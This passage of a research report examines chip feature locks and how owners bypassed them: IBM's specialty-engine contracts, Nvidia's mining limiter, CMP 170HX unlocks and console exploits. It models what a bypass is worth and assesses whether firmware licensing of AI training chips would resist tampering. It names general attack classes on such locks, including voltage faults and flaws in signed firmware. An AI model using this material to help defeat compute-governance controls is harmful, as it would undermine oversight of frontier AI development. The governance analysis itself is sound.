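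The companies settled a week later. According to Neon's announcement, quoted by Taft, the court had also ruled for IBM on the main question, finding that only "workloads expressly authorized by IBM" could run on specialty engines and that IBM's contracts prohibited software that enabled other work to run there. *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* (Vanderford, 2011) notes that the injunction required Neon to make a public announcement and that the case ended just before trial. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of what IBM's older contracts meant than a judgment after a full trial would have been.

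Neon was also poorly placed to keep fighting. One of its employees had admitted to reverse assembly and to destroying evidence, according to the High Court of Justice in *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors* (2025), a later English case involving some of the same people. A competitor that had developed the same product more carefully might have held out longer.

Neither side paid the other. Neon withdrew zPrime, ended its customers' licences, asked them to destroy their copies and agreed to give IBM the source code. The injunction also barred Neon, its investor John Moores and others from developing any software that would run unapproved work on specialty engines. Neon told customers that its other products were unaffected, but according to the High Court, its operations ended abruptly.

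IBM then sought payment from zPrime's users. Courthouse News reports that Austin let IBM's staff see zPrime's customer list, its code and the expert reports on it, so that they could collect charges they believed the users owed.

### Why a working bypass disappeared

zPrime's fate is unlike that of most bypasses in this report, since nobody is known to have stopped it by technical means. IBM's customers were few and easy to identify, and each had signed an agreement. IBM also had a good chance of detecting the bypass, because it charged by use and customers had to report that use. A customer that suddenly moved most of its work from the central processors to the specialty engines would have paid much less, and IBM could have asked why.

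If IBM was not satisfied with the answer, it could check. The 2013 customer agreement quoted by the High Court lets IBM verify compliance at every site where the customer uses IBM's programs, and requires the customer to keep records and system reports for that purpose. When Neon tried to keep its customer list secret, it argued that IBM did not need the list because it already had audit rights.

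The threat of a bill from IBM was probably not enough on its own to deter customers from using zPrime. Suppose a customer used it for two years, avoiding $10 million a year in IBM charges and paying Neon $3 million a year. The customer would gain $14 million if IBM never found out, and lose the $6 million it had paid Neon if IBM recovered all $20 million. It would therefore come out ahead on average if the chance of IBM recovering the money was below 70 percent.

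IBM could threaten to end a customer's licences, which would be much worse than a bill. IBM is now the only maker of new mainframes, according to the High Court, and z/OS runs only on those machines or on software that imitates them. A bank that lost the right to use z/OS could not quickly switch to another operating system. Few managers would take even a small risk of that to save $7 million a year, which helps explain why companies backed away before any court had decided whether IBM was right.

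zPrime also came from a single company with an address, investors and assets. One injunction stopped the sales, the updates and the support. Had hobbyists posted the program anonymously, IBM could not have recalled every copy, though the dependence of its customers would still have deterred many of them from using it. A bank is also unlikely to run its accounts on anonymous software with no support.

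Contract enforcement was slow, however. Neon sold zPrime for almost two years, during which at least 14 customers used it for real work.

### The rules on current mainframes

After the case, IBM wrote the restriction into its terms in detail. Its *License Agreement for Machine Code* (IBM, 2012) names zIIPs and zAAPs and forbids customers to use them for anything outside a published list. A customer who breaks the rule may have to pay the full price of the unapproved capacity, plus all the software charges it avoided since the first day of use. IBM may also end every licence for the machine. The list that IBM issued in January 2012 also cancelled all permitted uses on a machine if anyone attempted to bypass its technical limits.

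Two other terms address problems that chip sellers faced elsewhere. Customers must install changes to the technical limits within 30 days of being notified, or let IBM install them, whereas miners could decline Nvidia's new drivers. Someone who buys a used mainframe also has no right to run its built-in code without signing an agreement with IBM and paying a transfer fee. People who bought Nvidia's mining cards second-hand had no obligations to Nvidia, but IBM's terms are meant to give each new owner the same obligations as the previous one.

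The eligibility rules still apply. The *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* lists the zIIP among the specialty engines for the current z17 mainframe, and IBM's zIIP page still refers customers to the table of permitted uses. But IBM has relaxed the rules considerably. The *Authorized Use Table for Machines* (2023) allows zIIPs to run Linux programs in containers (self-contained packages) under z/OS, up to 70 percent of eligible Python work, and some predictions by AI models. IBM has also dropped a rule that limited customers to two zIIPs per central processor.

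New permissions in the 2023 table apply to engines that customers already own, but new restrictions apply only to capacity they acquire later. This addresses part of Neon's complaint about retroactive limits. If the table's text and IBM's technical limits differ, the stricter one applies. Extra work that ran because of a programming error would therefore still not be permitted, even if the customer did not cause the error.

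No successor to zPrime seems to have become widely known. The contract may be only part of the reason, since IBM may also have improved its technical checks after 2011. IBM has also allowed more kinds of work on the specialty processors, which leaves less to gain from a bypass.

### Anti-circumvention law and the GeForce data-centre clause

Most owners of gaming cards have no comparable relationship with Nvidia. Many buy from a shop and can use the card for years without the company's help. A contract clause can be much weaker under those conditions, as Nvidia's attempt to keep GeForce cards out of data centres shows.

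| | IBM's specialty engines | GeForce cards in data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | A few thousand organisations with signed agreements | Millions of people and companies, mostly unknown to Nvidia |
| What the seller permits | A detailed list of approved work | Any use outside a "datacenter", which the licence does not define |
| How the seller can detect a breach | Usage reports and audits | Tips, advertisements and requests for information |
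| What the buyer can lose | The right to run the operating system, plus years of back charges | The right to use the driver |

Nvidia added the clause around the end of 2017, when many of its customers already owned the cards. The Register found a copy of the licence dated 31 December without the clause. The clause could deter companies that operate openly, such as server makers, because they can't easily hide products they advertise and they need Nvidia to keep supplying them. The Register noted that it was a blow to server makers such as HPE and Dell, which might have sold GeForce servers for much less than Nvidia's own AI servers. The clause could do much less to deter a small company that bought cards in shops and put them in a rack, because the card does not check its location.

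Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence is stricter on paper. It has no exception for blockchain work, although an older GeForce licence with that exception was still on Nvidia's website in 2026. It bans bypassing any technical limit in the software and requires customers to provide information if Nvidia wants to verify their compliance. A breach still ends the licence, but its terms describe no way for Nvidia to switch off an installed driver. To enforce the clause against an unwilling customer, Nvidia would first have to find the customer and then generally go to arbitration.

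Anti-circumvention law can apply to people who never signed a contract. The DMCA prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. A seller might use it against someone who distributes a program that defeats a chip's firmware protection. But the law protects copyrighted works, including software, and gives the seller no general right to decide what a chip may calculate. A miner who wrote a new mining program that stayed below Nvidia's detection threshold probably did not violate the DMCA, because the program did not tamper with Nvidia's software.

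The Neon case could have clarified whether moving work to a forbidden processor counts as circumvention, but IBM dropped that claim before the court ruled on it. Even where the law clearly applies, the seller has to find a defendant the courts can reach. IBM could sue Neon, a company in Austin, but a chip maker may have nobody to sue if an anonymous developer abroad releases a tool that bypasses its restriction. By the time it finds someone, thousands of owners may have copied the tool.

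## How long the restrictions held and what a bypass was worth

IBM's customers gave up a program that could have saved them millions of dollars a year, and hobbyists spent whole evenings unlocking old graphics cards. Both choices make sense given what each group stood to gain and the expense, effort and risk involved. These factors also help explain why some restrictions lasted for weeks and others for years.

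### When a bypass pays

A bypass pays when N(v − c − pL) > F, where:

- N is the number of units on which people will use it
- v is the gain per unit, compared with the best use of the chip that the seller allows
- c is the cost of applying the bypass to one unit, including labour, parts and the average loss from ruined units
- p is the chance of a penalty, such as a bill or the loss of a licence
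- L is the size of that penalty per unit
- F is the one-off cost of finding the method

Dividing by N gives v − c − pL > F/N, so the net gain per unit only has to exceed that unit's share of the search cost. A class break spreads F across all owners of a model, so a gain of a few dollars per unit can justify an expensive search. A per-unit bypass also spreads F, but c is higher for every unit.

The person who pays F is often not the one who gains. Once someone publishes a method, F is zero for everybody else, and each owner only has to compare v with c + pL. Researchers and hobbyists may also pay F out of curiosity or for their reputation. The formula therefore predicts when a business would attack a lock better than it predicts when anyone at all would.

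The penalty L may not be a fixed amount per unit. IBM could end every licence for a mainframe over one misused processor, so a customer who misused one risked almost as much as a customer who misused ten.

### What the mining limiter cost a miner

HotHardware's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* put the price of ether, Ethereum's coin, at around $4,000 in autumn 2021. The network created two ether about every 13 seconds, or roughly 13,300 a day, worth $53 million. If all miners together ran at 700 million MH/s, roughly the level in October, each MH/s earned about 7.6 cents a day, not counting transaction fees.

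The CMP 170HX mines at 160 MH/s using 250 watts, and the RTX 3090 at about 110 MH/s using 300 watts, according to Tyson (2021), *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*. PCGamesN's *CMP 170HX price double RTX 3090* reports that the mining card cost twice as much as the gaming card, which implies about $2,250 for the RTX 3090. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, but its figures can illustrate how the limiter would have affected a card of that speed. The table assumes electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and the same power use at every mining rate.

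| Card | Ethereum rate | Daily income after electricity | Days to earn back the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX | 160 MH/s | $11.44 | 393 |
| RTX 3090 | 110 MH/s | $7.50 | 300 |
| The same card with a 70% bypass | 77 MH/s | $4.99 | 451 |
| The same card limited to half speed | 55 MH/s | $3.32 | 679 |

The limited card was still profitable to run. Its income would have covered electricity at up to 58 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a miner who already owned one had no reason to switch it off.

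A miner who bought a card when Tyson's article appeared would have had 325 days to earn back its price before Ethereum mining ended. At half speed, the card would have earned back less than half of that price. An unlimited card would have only just earned back its full price if income had stayed constant, but income fell because ether lost much of its value in 2022. A miner could recover some of the price by selling the card to a gamer. The limiter could therefore discourage purchases without making mining unprofitable, as long as miners expected it to hold.

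#### What a bypass earned

NBMiner's August 2021 update raised limited cards from 50 to about 70 percent of their full hash rate. On a 110 MH/s card, this was worth $1.67 a day at October's prices, or $443 over the 265 days until NiceHash's full unlock. If the developers kept 2 percent of the coins as a fee, they earned about $31 per card over the same period, against an assumed $200,000 cost of finding the method. Miners faced almost no chance of a penalty, since Nvidia had no contract with most of them that covered their choice of mining program and could not see who used one.

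On these assumptions, miners as a group made a net gain once 485 cards used the program. The developers received only the fee, so they needed about 6,450 cards to recover their costs. Even if falling coin prices had halved both gains, the required numbers would have been a tiny fraction of the millions of cards Nvidia sold.

A year later the gain had disappeared. PC Gamer estimated in October 2022 that a 300-watt card would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic. The magazine's test card reached 103 MH/s without the limiter, enough to pay for about a sixth of its electricity. Removing the limiter still made a card faster, but mining lost money either way.

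### Whether the limiter helped gamers

In its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* in May 2021, Nvidia told investors that the limiter should get more GeForce cards "into the hands of gamers at better prices". It expected miners to buy its CMP cards instead, and its accounts record those sales.

CMP sales started well. The Block's *Nvidia estimates $150 million in revenue from new crypto mining product* (2021) reported that Nvidia had raised its first-quarter forecast from $50 million to $150 million, and actual sales were $155 million. Nvidia then forecast $400 million for May to July, the first quarter in which it sold the wider range of limited cards, but sales reached only $266 million. Club386's *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed* gives $105 million for the following quarter. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reports $24 million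 for the fourth quarter and $550 million for the year, compared with $12.46 billion from gaming.

A drop in ether's price can explain the disappointing CMP sales in the summer, but not in the autumn. By October ether was back at around $4,000, yet CMP sales had fallen by 61 percent from the previous quarter. Some miners may have turned to limited gaming cards after NBMiner's update, or Nvidia may have had too few chips to make more mining cards. Either way, the CMP range did not absorb the demand for mining equipment. At the CMP 170HX's price of about $28 per MH/s, the $550 million Nvidia received for CMP cards would have bought 20 million MH/s, or 3 percent of the network's hash rate. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since Nvidia received less than the retail price.

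#### Card prices

Nvidia's mining cards were poor value, which may be the simplest reason for their weak sales. In April 2021 TechRadar's *Gigabyte Nvidia CMP 30HX for sale online* reported that the cheapest model was listed at about $720 for 26 MH/s, or about $28 per MH/s. The RTX 3060 was reselling for two to three times its list price of $329. At its full 41 MH/s, it cost $16 to $24 per MH/s, so TechRadar expected miners to keep buying it and use one of the workarounds. At the limited rate of 21.7 MH/s, it cost $30 to $45 per MH/s. The limiter could have made the mining card the better purchase, but the faulty driver had already undermined the limiter.

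These resale prices also show that the RTX 3060 was still selling far above its list price two months after launch, even though it had launched with the limiter. This doesn't prove that miners were still buying it, because gamers were short of cards too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Gaming, Datacenter GPU Sales Set Records as Mining Craze Continues* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, saying that the effect of mining on gaming sales was "hard to determine".

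A price gap between limited and unlimited versions of the same model would be better evidence. The two should cost about the same if gamers set the price, but the unlimited version should cost much more if miners did, because at October's rates the limiter cut a 110 MH/s card's earnings by $4.18 a day. The comparison works only with cards of similar age and condition. From late May 2021, Nvidia made the affected models only with the limiter, so buyers increasingly had to choose between a new limited card and a used unlimited one.

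#### Supply and coin prices

During a shortage, a limiter can change who gets the cards but not how many there are. By January 2022 nearly all of Nvidia's desktop cards from that generation had the limiter, and gaming revenue still rose 6 percent from the previous quarter. Cards with the limiter clearly sold, but the revenue figure does not show who bought them. Nvidia wrote that it had "limited visibility" into mining demand. Xing notes that US regulators had penalised the company for obscuring its mining revenue, which is a reason not to rely entirely on its account.

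The events of 2022 suggest that coin prices mattered more to miners than the limiter did. If the limiter had been keeping miners out, NiceHash's full unlock in May should have brought them back, but according to PC Gamer, falling coin prices had made mining hard to profit from for much of the year, and demand for graphics cards had already weakened. The magazine also dismissed the theory that Nvidia removed the limiter to sell leftover cards to miners, because so few miners were still buying.

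The limiter probably deterred some miners in the summer of 2021, when limited cards ran at half speed and nobody knew how long that would last. The number of extra cards that gamers got as a result is unknown, and there is no good evidence that gamers paid less. The limiter may still have been worthwhile for Nvidia as a public response to angry customers, since it did not obviously reduce the company's sales.

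### How the reward for unlocking the CMP 170HX grew

The CMP 170HX launched on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It cost about $4,500, and few owners would have wanted to unlock it for AI, because each day spent on other work would have cost them more than $11 in mining income. The Merge ended that income, and the price fell sharply. The reviewer who first worked around the slow arithmetic paid $500 for a used card in 2023. By early 2026 cards sold for roughly $100 to $200, according to Digital Citizen.

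After the software unlock that summer, sellers asked for $1,200 to $2,000. In November Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* valued the card at $2,500 and an A100 with 80 GB at $20,000. Price rises across the used market explain little of this, since Murtaza (2026), in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, found an average increase of only 5.7% over six weeks. But a shortage of memory chips had made any card with 64 GB unusually attractive, and Tom's Hardware presented the unlock as a way around high prices.

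The jump gives a rough measure of v − c. Buyers were bidding for cards that still had to be unlocked, so they should have paid no more than the value of an unlocked card minus the trouble and risk of unlocking it. The midpoint of the price range rose by $1,450. Xing's estimates of Nvidia's sales range from about 12,000 to 37,000 cards, which would put the total gain between $17 million and $54 million. That is too high, because miners have scrapped some cards and sellers don't always get their asking price. If a tenth of the cards brought that gain, the total would still be at least $1.7 million, enough to pay a small team of specialists for a year or more.

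Most of this money went to people who already had the cards. Someone who bought one for $2,000 paid for the bypass before knowing how much memory would work, and Digital Citizen called such a purchase a "hardware lottery".

#### Whether the hardware method was worth the extra work

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 15 hours one hobbyist spent on the voltage-fault method would cost $750. Parts add at most $10, by Leong's figures, and an assumed 10 percent chance of ruining a $2,500 card adds an expected $250, for a total of about $1,010.

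Because the software unlock is free, the hardware method is worth only what it adds to a card that already has that unlock, usually 16 GB of memory and about 54 processing blocks. Popular AI gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which needs 70 GB at eight bits per weight, before working space, and so fits in 80 GB but not in 64 GB. For someone who wants to run that model on one card, $1,010 is cheap compared with buying an A100, but only the extra speed could justify the expense if the owner's models fit in 64 GB.

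#### A premium on old console firmware

Game consoles provide another market price for a bypass. *Used PS5 Consoles Are Now 66 % More Expensive Than New PS5s* (Parreno, 2026) reports that US shops were asking up to $1,500 for used consoles, which implies a new price of about $900 and a premium of about $600. A social media post attributed the premium to older firmware that owners could unlock. This explanation fits the higher price for used consoles, but asking prices do not show how many people paid them.

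Buyers paid a premium for consoles that Sony had not yet updated, whereas the software unlock raised the price of the CMP 170HX generally. Firmware updates can reduce the number of devices that can still be bypassed, which limits the bypass's spread but makes each remaining device more valuable.

### The cases compared

Times in the table run from the first sale of the affected product to a public demonstration of a bypass. A full bypass restores everything the restriction took away, except where a limit is listed in the table.

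| Restriction | Where the check sat | First bypass | Full bypass | Cost per unit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter, RTX 3060 | Driver and card firmware | 18 days | 18 days, for one card per computer | A download | 19 MH/s more |
| Mining limiter, second version | Driver and card firmware | 11 weeks | 11 months | A download | Up to twice the Ethereum income |
| Mining limiter, third version | Driver and card firmware | Under 4 months, to 90% of full speed | None before Nvidia withdrew it | A download | Up to twice the Ethereum income |
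| CMP 170HX | Card firmware and fuses | About 2 years | 5 years 2 months | Rewriting each program, then a download, then about $10 and up to 15 hours | Over $1,000 in 2026 |
| RTX 5090 D | Unpublished | None known | None known | Unknown | At most 41% more AI speed |
| Intel Upgrade Service | Intel's server, then the processor | None known | None known | Unknown | $50 |
| Intel On Demand | Processor | None known | None known | Unknown | An unpublished licence fee |
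| Sharing gaming cards | Host driver | 2.5 years (Turing) to 5 years (Pascal) | Same | A modified driver | No need for a data-centre card |
| Video encoding cap | Driver | Before Nvidia first raised the cap | Same | A modified driver | More simultaneous videos |
| Direct transfer, RTX 4090 | Driver | About 18 months | Same | A modified driver | Small for many jobs |
| AVX-512, early chips | Microcode | At launch | At launch | Half the cores on the top model | One set of instructions |
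| AVX-512, later chips | Fuse | None known | None known | Unknown | One set of instructions |
| Nvidia card firmware, GeForce 900 to RTX 20 | Card | Almost 9 years | Same | New firmware and a void warranty | A modest gain in speed |
| Nintendo Switch | Boot ROM | Under 14 months | Same | Physical access at each cold start | Unapproved programs and pirated games |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | Operating system | About 16 months | None known | An app and old firmware | Unapproved programs until power-off |
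| Original Xbox One | Boot ROM | Over 12 years | Same | Wiring, equipment and thousands of attempts | Unapproved programs and pirated games |
| Tesla seat heaters | Signed boot chain and gateway | About 2 years | Same | Wiring and a voltage fault | The price of one feature |
| IBM specialty engines | Operating system and contract | About 3 years for the zIIP | None known; up to 90% of CICS work after 4 years | 10–20% of two-year savings, each year | Up to $10 million a year for one customer |
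| GeForce data-centre clause | Contract only | At once | At once | The risk of losing the driver licence | Thousands of dollars per card |

The reward for a bypass seems to explain much of the difference in how long restrictions lasted, for example between the mining limiter and the simpler check on sharing gaming cards. But bypassing IBM's restriction offered by far the largest reward, and the restriction still lasted about three years, perhaps because few outsiders had a mainframe on which to develop a bypass. The Xbox One's restrictions also lasted much longer than reward alone would suggest, given the console's fame among researchers.

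How long a lock lasts after launch is a poor measure of how hard it is to break. The CMP 170HX's fuses lasted more than five years, but for most of that time hardly anyone had a reason to attack them. Kate published the fuse bypass only five months after Pry's paper showed how much of the card's capability was locked. Hours of skilled work would be a better measure, but attackers rarely record them.

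### Why the record is hard to generalise from

Ten of the table's nineteen rows come from Nvidia, which also designed the Switch's chip, and three of those ten are versions of one mining limiter. The rows are therefore not independent tests, and a habit in Nvidia's engineering could affect much of the table without being typical of other chip makers.

Journalists are also more likely to report a restriction that was bypassed than one that held. Suppose chip makers imposed 100 restrictions and owners bypassed 20 of them. If journalists reported 90 percent of the bypasses but only 10 percent of the restrictions that held, a reader would find 18 failures and 8 successes. The failure rate would appear to be 69 percent instead of 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is hard to avoid.

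Secret bypasses bias the record the other way. Private mining groups claimed to have beaten the second limiter before NBMiner did, and a miner with a working method had good reason to hide it, because each competitor who adopted it would reduce that miner's share of the coins. A cloud company that broke a licence check would also be unlikely to disclose it.

The locks with no known bypass, which few people had much reason to attack, also differ in age. The RTX 5090 D's lock is less than two years old, so it is weaker evidence of durability than a lock that has gone unbroken for ten. The usual statistical method treats each unbroken lock as having lasted at least as long as its current age, without assuming that it will last forever. Averaging only the broken locks would make restrictions look less durable than they are.

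Even the table's entries for old locks could change. AI coding tools may be lowering both F and c, and v can rise long after the seller can no longer change the chip, as it did for the CMP 170HX.

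## Whether these cases show that a chip limit on AI training would fail

Several researchers have proposed using signed firmware and licences to stop anyone from training AI models above a permitted scale. The firmware would count the work an AI chip does, and would stop the chip or slow it sharply unless the chip held a valid licence from a regulator. Because miners and hobbyists got around Nvidia's restrictions, it is reasonable to expect this limit to fail too if a hostile government has the chips and only firmware enforces the limit. Failure is much less certain for a company whose data centres a regulator can inspect.

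### A chip that stops without a licence

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out an early design in detail. The design builds on "offline licensing", which two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had described in January of that year.

Each licence is a small signed file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and checks that the regulator signed it, that it names this chip and that its licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. The firmware then records the licence as used and counts down the allowance as the chip works. The chip halts when the allowance reaches zero and stays halted until the owner supplies another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would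 last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

The design needs three security features:

- **Firmware verification:** an owner cannot install a version without the meter.
- **Rollback protection:** an owner cannot go back to signed firmware from before the limit existed.
- **Secure memory:** the chip keeps its identity and its record of used licences where the owner cannot change them. Otherwise an owner could erase the record and use one licence forever.

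Nvidia mentions code authentication and rollback protection in its documentation for the H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. Petrie inferred that the H100 has all three features, but could not tell how much secure memory was free. On that basis, a prototype of the limit might take three months to build and a sturdier version might take six, and an update could add the limit to chips that customers already owned.

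Petrie expected this to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware does not have to detect what kind of work the chip is doing. Every program uses cycles, so disguising a training run would not help. But the meter does not measure the size of the run the chip has joined. If each chip may do 10^21 operations, 100,000 chips can together do 10^26, the level at which a 2023 US order, no longer in force, required developers to report a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which a developer splits a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. The regulator therefore has to limit scale by deciding how many licences each owner gets, which requires knowing who has the chips. Other proposals would limit the connections between chips.

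### What later assessments found

Later work mostly agrees that firmware licensing is possible but doubts that it would be secure. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate it as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with hardware-security researchers and lists as an open question whether today's signature checks are suitable for protecting a licence system. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), CNAS judges that the protections on Nvidia's newest data-centre chips would probably not withstand an attacker with physical access.

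Petrie came to share this doubt. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concedes that a firmware lock could have single points of failure and proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would control an essential function, such as part of the addition logic, and would disable that function unless the circuit had recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers that transistor budget tight once each circuit also has defences against voltage faults and against attackers who measure its power use.

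Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale and puts hardware off-switches in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A maker that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. Until then, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few controls or none. A firmware limit is the only kind that could arrive soon, and it is also the kind most like the commercial locks that owners have broken.

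### Intel On Demand as a precedent

Supporters of licensing often cite Intel On Demand, the programme that sold licences to turn on disabled features of Xeon processors. O'Gara and colleagues give it as an example of a licensing system already in commercial use, and Al Ramiah and colleagues call it "a real-world precedent". According to Ansari, RAND compared Intel On Demand to a scheme in which a GPU would drop to 1 percent of its speed when its licence expired.

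The precedent does show that Intel could mass-produce a processor that checked signed licences itself, without an internet connection, and rejected those meant for another processor. Server makers also managed to issue the licences to ordinary business customers.

The On Demand case does not show that a chip can enforce licence renewal, however. A one-time On Demand licence never expired, and the documented licence format had no expiry date, while the AI proposals depend on licences expiring. Customers also had much less reason to break the lock, because a Xeon without a licence lost only an accelerator or two and otherwise worked normally, whereas an unlicensed AI chip would be nearly worthless. The lack of a known bypass is therefore weak evidence that a similar lock would withstand people who badly wanted to break it.

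Intel On Demand has become a weaker commercial precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, and Intel archived the programme's code two months later. In April 2026, Ansari still described On Demand as "commercially viable" in a summary of RAND's 2024 report.

Nvidia's licence system for shared GPUs is closer to the proposals in that it lets customers renew licences offline. For a data centre with no outside connection, the customer downloads licences from a website and loads them onto a local server, much as the owner of an isolated AI cluster would have to. This shows that offline renewal is practical for honest customers. But software on the customer's own computers checks the licences, so the system is not evidence that a dishonest customer couldn't bypass the check.

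### The pessimistic argument

The case for expecting failure can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Owners bypassed chip restrictions when the reward for doing so was large.
2. The causes of those failures are common to firmware restrictions in general.
3. AI developers and governments would have more to gain from a bypass than miners or hobbyists did, and more skill.
4. A bypass would spread among AI chips as easily as it did among consumer cards, and would be as hard to notice.
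5. A firmware limit on AI training would therefore fail.

A miner who unlocked one card earned more from it the same day, but one unlocked AI chip is of little use for a very large training run. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, and 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. A limit set at that level would fail only if someone could bypass it on tens of thousands of chips. An attacker would need to unlock fewer chips to exceed a lower limit. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in under ten months.

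### Whether a strong reward was enough

Owners broke most of the restrictions they had strong reasons to attack, but sometimes this took a long time. Miners needed 11 months to defeat the second mining limiter completely, and the original Xbox One lasted more than 12 years. Hobbyists do not seem to have managed to share Ampere gaming cards at all, and IBM used its contracts to remove zPrime from the market.

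A limit on AI training only has to last until the chips it covers are no longer useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that this happens 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. With two years between generations, a lock would have to hold for about five or six years from the chip's release. The mining limiter fell far short of that. The firmware lock on the CMP 170HX came close, at four years and nine months, but for most of that time hardly anyone wanted to break it.

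Old chips can also remain dangerous after leading developers have moved on, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Ansari considers this a structural threat to any fixed threshold. A lock must therefore hold for longer, which strengthens the case that a chip limit would fail. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form: when there was a strong reward for bypassing a restriction, it failed within the useful life of the hardware, with a few exceptions.

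### Which causes of failure would carry over

A licence meter on the chip would avoid some of the weaknesses that owners exploited earlier.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would it affect a licence meter? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed disguised work | Mining limiter | No, if the chip counts all work |
| The check ran on the owner's computer | Sharing gaming cards | No, if the chip makes the check |
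| The seller released software without the limit | Driver 470.05 | Possibly |
| Signed firmware contained a memory error | CMP 170HX | Yes |
| A voltage fault upset a check | CMP 170HX, original Xbox One | Yes, unless the chip has good defences |
| Writing more fuses could relax a limit | CMP 170HX | Only if the maker repeats the design |

Memory errors are the most serious problem for the 2024 proposal because they defeated the protection it relies on. Petrie warned that owners who had not installed the repair could exploit one faulty signed release indefinitely. Nvidia's record since then gives little reason for confidence. Besides the CMP 170HX case, a firmware exploit removed a throttle that had held AI calculations to half speed on three generations of gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. It doubled the RTX 4090's peak tensor-core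 rate and sped up matrix calculations on the RTX 3090 Ti by up to 80 percent. This is an even broader class break than an exploit that unlocks a single model.

Hopper and Blackwell chips, which matter most for AI, have their own form of secure boot, according to *gpu* (Hubbard, 2026), a change to Nvidia's Linux driver. An attack on the older design might therefore not work on them. But new code can contain new mistakes, and the lack of a public break so far is only weak evidence that no government laboratory has found one.

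#### Forcing owners to update

Miners could refuse Nvidia's new driver and keep mining, but an AI chip with an expiring licence would soon stop working without a new one. A regulator could withhold the new licence until the owner installed the repair. CNAS lists this among the benefits of licensing.

The update works only on chips that the meter still controls. An attacker who has already disabled the check needs no more licences and can ignore the update. The regulator therefore has to learn of a flaw before many people have used it, which is most likely if researchers report flaws instead of selling them. Petrie suggested paying rewards for such reports. But a government that found a flaw would probably keep it secret until it needed to use it.

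#### Many circuits instead of one

Petrie's 2025 design uses multiple security circuits to counter voltage faults. If a fault had a 1 in 100 chance of disabling each circuit, and the circuits failed independently, it would have a 1 in 10^20 chance of disabling ten at once. But circuits that share a power supply may fail together, so the design also varies the timing of their checks and adds detectors for voltage faults.

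Copying a circuit thousands of times gives no protection against a mistake in its logic, because every copy contains the same mistake. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs that use different kinds of cryptography. This should help, though it means more designs to test. No one has yet built such a chip for attackers to try to break.

#### Sellers' commitment and chip makers' objections

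Nvidia released driver 470.05 by mistake, but the mining limiter was never central to its business, and a limit required by law might get more money and care. But a chip maker could still do only the minimum, since buyers would prefer a chip without the limit. Petrie recommended outside auditors because manufacturers may care most about keeping cost and disruption low.

Nvidia has publicly opposed remote controls on its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber mainly argued that hackers and hostile governments could also use a built-in way to disable a chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because days earlier China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

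CNAS anticipates part of this objection. It distinguishes a licence that expires on a known schedule from a switch that someone can flip at will, and does not advocate the switch. A known schedule gives customers time to respond, but a regulator that refuses every renewal can still stop all the chips within weeks. Stolen keys and malicious lockouts are therefore also problems for the design. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist giving a foreign authority this power, whatever its technical form.

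Chip makers could have a reason to cooperate. In October 2023 the US government asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt such chips from export controls. A company that needed a working lock to sell in a closed market would want the lock to work, though perhaps not after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues add that similar controls could help sellers enforce their own terms, such as bans on using gaming cards in data centres.

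### Who would gain from a bypass

AI chips are worth far more than mining cards, but the gain from a bypass depends on what the owner could do without one. A developer who can get a licence saves only the cost and delay of licensing. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, bought for $30,000 each ($3 billion in total), and expects to use them for five years. A month's delay wastes about $50 million of their value. If the company would lose its $3 billion data centre when caught, avoiding a month's delay is worth the risk only if the chance of discovery is below 1.7 percent. A company that hoped to beat a rival to an important new model might value the month far more and accept a higher risk.

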